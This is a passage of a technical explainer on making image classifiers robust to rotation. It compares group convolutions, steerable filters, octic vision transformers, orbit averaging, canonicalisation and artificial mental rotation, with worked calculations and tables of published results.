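These comparisons keep the number of learned weights roughly constant, but not the amount of arithmetic. In the digit experiment, an ordinary layer with 20 input maps, 20 output maps and three-by-three filters has 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights. The group version has 10 filters, each covering 40 input maps, so it has 10 × 40 × 9 = 3,600 weights. But it applies every filter in four orientations, which takes 14,400 multiplications per position instead of 3,600. With five filters, each covering 20 input maps, it would need the same amount of arithmetic as the ordinary layer and only 900 weights.

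### Steerable filters for finer angles

Finer rotations require copies of the filter at angles such as 45 degrees, which do not map a small grid of weights onto itself. Interpolating such a small grid can distort the filter severely. Steerable filters avoid this problem. A filter is steerable if every rotated version of it is a weighted sum of a few fixed basis filters. One example is an edge detector built from a horizontal filter G_x and a vertical filter G_y:

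G_θ = cos θ · G_x + sin θ · G_y.

If G_x gives 3 and G_y gives 4 at some point, the software can calculate the output of the detector at 30 degrees as 0.87 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.6 without rotating any weights.

Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, applied this idea to filters that a network learns. Their basis filters are circular harmonics,

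ψ(r, φ) = τ(r) e^(ikφ),

where r is the distance from the filter's centre, φ is the direction, τ is a ring-shaped profile and k is the number of times the pattern repeats around the ring. Rotating such a filter by θ multiplies it by e^(−ikθ). The network learns how much of each harmonic to include, and it obtains the filter at any other angle by multiplying each of these weights by the matching factor. The layers then work like group convolutions, with as many orientations as the developer chooses.

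Weiler and colleagues report that using more than four orientations improved results significantly, and that their network was the first to exceed 99% accuracy on the rotated digits. With n orientations, it needs 1/n as many weights as an ordinary network that learns each orientation separately. It requires about as much computation as an ordinary network with the same total number of maps.

*Harmonic Networks* (2016) uses circular harmonics as filters instead of a fixed set of orientations. Rotating an image patch by θ multiplies the response of a filter of order m by e^(imθ). The orders add up from layer to layer, so if they sum to zero along every path through the network, the factors cancel and the output in theory stays the same at any angle.

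The pixel grid prevents exact invariance at angles other than quarter turns. Rotating the test image requires interpolation, and each layer evaluates its filters only at grid points, so its sums approximate the continuous calculation slightly differently at each angle. Weiler and colleagues limit k in each ring because the grid cannot represent patterns that repeat too often. Activation functions and downsampling add aliasing.

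A filter rotated to a limited number of orientations also responds less strongly to patterns that lie between them. Suppose its response is 5 cos α, where α is the angle between the filter and the pattern. With four orientations, the largest response is 5 if the pattern lines up with one of them, but only 3.5 if it lies halfway between two. With eight orientations, the halfway response is 4.6.

### What attention needs

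A transformer's attention layer computes a score for each pair of vectors x_i and x_j:

score(i, j) = (W_q x_i) · (W_k x_j),

where W_q and W_k are learned matrices. The formula contains no positions, so attention alone is already equivariant to quarter turns of the grid, but only because it ignores order altogether.

Relative positional encoding supplies the missing information by adding a vector P for the offset between the two positions:

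score(i, j) = (W_q x_i) · (W_k (x_j + P_(j−i))).

A quarter turn changes an offset of (3, 0) into (0, 3), which has a different positional encoding vector. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (Romero and Cordonnier, 2020) therefore requires positional encodings that are invariant to the group. Giving (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) the same vector would be the crudest way to do this, but the layer could then no longer distinguish "above" from "beside".

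Their group self-attention keeps the direction by attaching an orientation to every position, much as a group convolution does. If the encoding makes one copy of the layer attend to the neighbour on the right, the other three copies attend to the neighbours above, on the left and below. A counterclockwise quarter turn moves the right-hand neighbour to the position above, so the second copy now produces the first copy's earlier result. The outputs turn with the image and move one place along, like the responses (5, 1, 0, 2). Romero and Cordonnier report that these networks consistently did better than the same kind of network without built-in equivariance.

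### Octic vision transformers

Standard vision transformers divide an image into patches. When the image rotates, the contents of each patch rotate too, so an equivariant version also needs a special patch embedding. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built such transformers for the octic group, which consists of the four quarter turns with and without a mirror reflection. In each patch vector, some numbers never change under these transformations, some only change sign, and others form pairs (a, b) that become (−b, a) after a quarter turn.

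The positional encoding must follow the same rules. When a quarter turn moves one grid position to another, it must also transform the first position's vector into the second's. The four corners can therefore still have different vectors, but the network learns only one and derives the other three.

The design also reduces computation. An equivariant linear layer cannot mix parts that transform differently, so most entries of its weight matrix are zero. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, an ordinary layer has about 1.05 million weights and performs as many multiplications. The octic layer has 131,000 weights, an eighth as many, and performs 197,000 multiplications, 5.33 times fewer. *Quick ViTs* extends an idea from *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025), which built only mirror symmetry into transformers and convolutional networks and roughly halved their weights and computation.

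Nordström and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, both with octic layers in the first half of the network and ordinary layers in the second. Halfway through, the invariant version converts the features into quantities that do not change, such as the length of each pair (a, b). The hybrid version skips this conversion.

| Model | Upright accuracy | Change under random quarter turns (points) | Multiplications per image (billions) | Images per second |
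|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, ordinary | 84.6% | −12.6 | 167.8 | 569 |
| ViT-H, invariant | 84.7% | 0.0 | 104.0 | 657 |
| ViT-H, hybrid | 85.0% | −13.4 | 102.3 | 660 |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 84.2% | −13.4 | 61.9 | 1,421 |
| ViT-L, invariant | 84.0% | 0.0 | 38.5 | 1,618 |
| ViT-L, hybrid | 84.5% | −13.6 | 37.7 | 1,615 |

The invariant ViT-H matches the ordinary one on upright photographs with 38% less arithmetic. It processes only 15% more images per second, because the smaller matrices do not keep the graphics processor fully busy. The hybrid networks lose as much accuracy under quarter turns as the ordinary ones, so equivariant early layers do not make a classifier invariant if its later layers use the orientation. (The losses of the ordinary networks come from published weights that had trained for twice as long, so small differences in that column mean little.)

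Building in invariance to quarter turns helped at 45 degrees, where invariance is not guaranteed. The invariant ViT-H lost 5.4 points at that angle, and the ordinary one lost 13.1.

Good accuracy on upright images depends on making only half of the layers octic. A ViT-L with octic layers throughout reached 79.5%, compared with 84.0% for the half-octic invariant version. The fully octic network has far fewer weights, which may explain part of the loss. Nordström and colleagues suggest that the hybrid networks usually do best because ImageNet photographs are upright and their orientation helps classify them.

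Another test used images of white blood cells, which have no upright position. The invariant ViT-L did better than the ordinary one on most measures. Rotating the test images hardly affected the ordinary network, so the benefit of built-in invariance here was better accuracy rather than stability.

### Averaging predictions over the orbit

A developer can make any existing classifier f invariant to quarter turns by running it on all four orientations of the image and averaging the class probabilities:

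F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)],

where r is a quarter turn. If the input arrives already turned, the average becomes

F(rx) = ¼ [f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) + f(r⁴x)].

Four quarter turns restore the original image, so r⁴x = x. The sum in F(rx) has the same four terms as the sum in F(x), in a different order, so F(rx) = F(x). Repeating the argument proves the same for half and three-quarter turns. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for convolutional networks, transformers and models available only through a web service. Unlike majority voting over random transformations, the method uses no randomness.

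The guarantee requires square images, because a quarter turn maps a square pixel grid onto itself without interpolation. Averaging over the eight rotations of C8 would be only approximately invariant, since two interpolated 45-degree turns do not give the same pixels as one quarter turn.

Averaging a classifier's predictions over four orientations takes four passes and can make the answer worse. Suppose a network trained on upright photographs gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "boat" 0.1 for an upright car, but gives "car" 0.3 and "boat" 0.7 at each of the other three orientations. The average is 0.45 for "car" and 0.55 for "boat", so the classifier is now wrong at every orientation, including upright, where it used to be right. The method suits networks that already do reasonably well at all four orientations, such as those trained on tissue slides or on rotated images.

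For a fixed amount of computation, building in equivariance seems to work better than averaging over rotations. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* describes a version of VMamba-T that averages over the four quarter turns during both training and testing. It has half the usual width, so its four passes take about as much computation as one pass through the original. It reached 84.5% on ImageNet-100, compared with 87.8% for the original and 88.6% for EQ-VMamba-T, which has the symmetry built into its layers. Averaging may do worse because it combines the four orientations only at the output, while the equivariant layers combine them in every block. The result does not show how well averaging would work with a full-width network that is already trained.

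### Turning the image upright first

Canonicalisation estimates the angle a(x) of an image and turns the image back by that amount before classifying it. The classifier receives

c(x) = R_(−a(x)) x,

where R_t rotates an image by t. Suppose the estimate is equivariant, meaning that turning the image by t always adds t to it. Then, apart from interpolation,

c(R_t x) = R_(−a(x)−t) R_t x = R_(−a(x)) x = c(x),

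and the classifier receives the same image whatever the rotation.

Canonicalisation can give an invariant result even when the angle estimate is wrong, as long as the error is consistent. If the estimator is always wrong by 40 degrees, the result is still invariant, but the classifier receives tilted images and may be less accurate. Inconsistent errors break invariance. If the estimate is 10 degrees for an upright image and 85 degrees after a quarter turn, the corrected images differ by 15 degrees. A large error can also turn an upright image upside down, so canonicalisation can cause mistakes on images that needed no correction.

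For quarter turns, a scoring function can replace the angle estimate. It scores the image in all four orientations, and the classifier receives only the one with the highest score. A rotated input has the same four orientations, so the same one is chosen and the method is exactly invariant unless two scores tie. Nordström and colleagues tried a similar selection on the final features of their fully octic ViT-L and got 79.5% accuracy, the same as when they took absolute values and lengths.

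Objects without an upright pose are harder to handle. An angle estimator usually learns from images that a program has rotated by known angles. If the original images already lie at random angles, as galaxies do, then galaxies rotated by 30 degrees look the same as a group as galaxies rotated by 200 degrees, so the estimator can't learn to distinguish the angles. Its estimates will be arbitrary and may differ between two copies of the same galaxy. A scoring function can still choose consistently, but for a nearly round object the four scores may be so close that a little noise changes the choice. An upside-down handwritten 9 is another problem, because it looks like an upright 6.

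### Artificial mental rotation

Artificial mental rotation (AMR), published in 2025, is a canonicalisation method for existing convolutional networks and vision transformers. It is named after the idea that people recognise a rotated object by turning it in their minds. A small add-on network takes features from several depths of the classifier and predicts the image's rotation as one of 360 whole-degree angles. AMR then rotates the image back by that angle and runs the classifier again.

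The AMR add-on is trained while the classifier stays frozen. It learns to recover the random angles by which upright photographs have been rotated, so it needs no other labels. The tests used ImageNet, Stanford Cars and Oxford Pet, with eight convolutional networks from the ResNet, ResNeXt and EfficientNet families and, on ImageNet only, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All images had a circular mask, and the test images were rotated in steps of two degrees. The table gives accuracy averaged over networks and, for the rotated images, over angles.

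| Dataset | Upright images, ordinary network | Rotated, ordinary network | Rotated, network trained on rotations | Rotated, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.7% | 16.5% | 61.8% | 79.6% |
| Oxford Pet | 74.1% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 71.2% |

The abstract of the AMR paper reports an average "top-1 error" of 0.743 for AMR and 0.626 for rotation augmentation, but the paper's tables show that these figures are accuracies, so AMR did better. Averaging the results of the eight convolutional networks over the three datasets reproduces both figures, so they exclude the vision transformer. The advertised 19% improvement is relative, and the absolute difference is 11.7 percentage points.

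On ImageNet, AMR beat rotation augmentation by 7.8 points for ResNet-18, 3.7 for ResNet-152 and 16.6 for the vision transformer. The networks trained on rotated images had more to learn than those trained on upright ones but were trained for the same length of time. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap, particularly for the transformer.

AMR could have learned to detect traces left by the rotation software instead of the pictures' content. To check this, the developers printed seven ImageNet pictures, turned the prints by hand and photographed each at twelve angles. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 57% of the 84 photographs correctly, and the same network with AMR classified 96%. Seven pictures are a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that AMR depends on such traces.

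AMR roughly doubles the computation because each image passes through the classifier twice. A ResNet-50 uses about 4 billion operations per image without AMR and 8.6 billion with it, and its speed falls from 474 to 233 images per second. Adding AMR can still be a better use of computing power than switching to a larger classifier. ResNet-50 with AMR reached 75.5% on rotated ImageNet pictures, while a ResNet-152 trained on rotated images reached 73.0% and used 12 billion operations.

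The method also lowers accuracy on upright images, in the case of ResNet-50 from 76.5% to 75.1%. Since it raises accuracy on rotated images from 53.7% to 75.5%, it reduces the total number of errors if more than about 6% of the images are rotated:

1.4 / (1.4 + 21.8) = 0.06.

For a ResNet-50 trained on rotated images, the same calculation gives 35%.

Without further training, the ImageNet version of AMR also corrected the angles of images for a network that outlines objects. Rotation had reduced that network's average overlap with the correct regions from 57.6% to 32.7%, and AMR raised it to 55.2%. However, the datasets consist mainly of things with a usual upright position, so the results do not show how AMR would perform on tissue slides or galaxies. The tests also measure average accuracy, not consistency or worst-case accuracy, and a single bad angle estimate can still change an answer.

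### Choosing a method

The accuracies below come from different networks and datasets, so each should be compared only with the ordinary network in the same row.

| Method | Guarantee | Accuracy on upright images | Cost per image | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 group convolution | exact for quarter turns | 91.2%, ordinary 90.6% (CIFAR-10) | 4 times the arithmetic with equal weights, or equal arithmetic with fewer weights | whole network |
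| Steerable filters | exact for quarter turns if the number of orientations is a multiple of four, approximate in between | not compared | like an ordinary network with as many maps | whole network |
| Invariant octic ViT-H | exact for quarter turns and mirror images | 84.7%, ordinary 84.6% (ImageNet) | 62% of the arithmetic | whole network |
| Orbit averaging | exact for quarter turns | can fall if the network knows only upright images | 4 passes | none |
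| AMR with ResNet-50 | none | 75.1%, ordinary 76.5% (ImageNet) | 2 passes and a small add-on | add-on only |
| Rotation augmentation, ResNet-50 | none | 69.2%, ordinary 76.5% (ImageNet) | 1 pass | whole network |

For the equivariant layers, exactness also requires that downsampling divides the image evenly. An exact guarantee for quarter turns can be of little use if the camera tilts by 20 degrees. Among the methods that keep the existing classifier, AMR has the strongest evidence for everyday photographs at arbitrary angles. Orbit averaging is easier to use for images without an upright position because it doesn't require estimating an angle.

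If a developer can train a new network, built-in equivariance can help most on images without a fixed orientation. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* compares VMamba-S with its equivariant version on outlining objects. The equivariant version increased the overlap with the correct regions from 40.9% to 44.0% on the overhead images of LoveDA and from 56.1% to 61.1% on the medical images of MoNuSAC, but reduced it from 41.7% to 39.9% on the everyday scenes of ADE20K. It had less than a third as many weights, which may have limited it on the everyday scenes.

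One can also combine AMR with orbit averaging by applying AMR to all four quarter turns of an image and averaging the four answers. The combination would be exactly invariant to quarter turns, because the proof for orbit averaging holds for any function f, including one that contains an angle estimator. It should also keep most of AMR's tolerance of other angles, and it would require about eight passes through the classifier.
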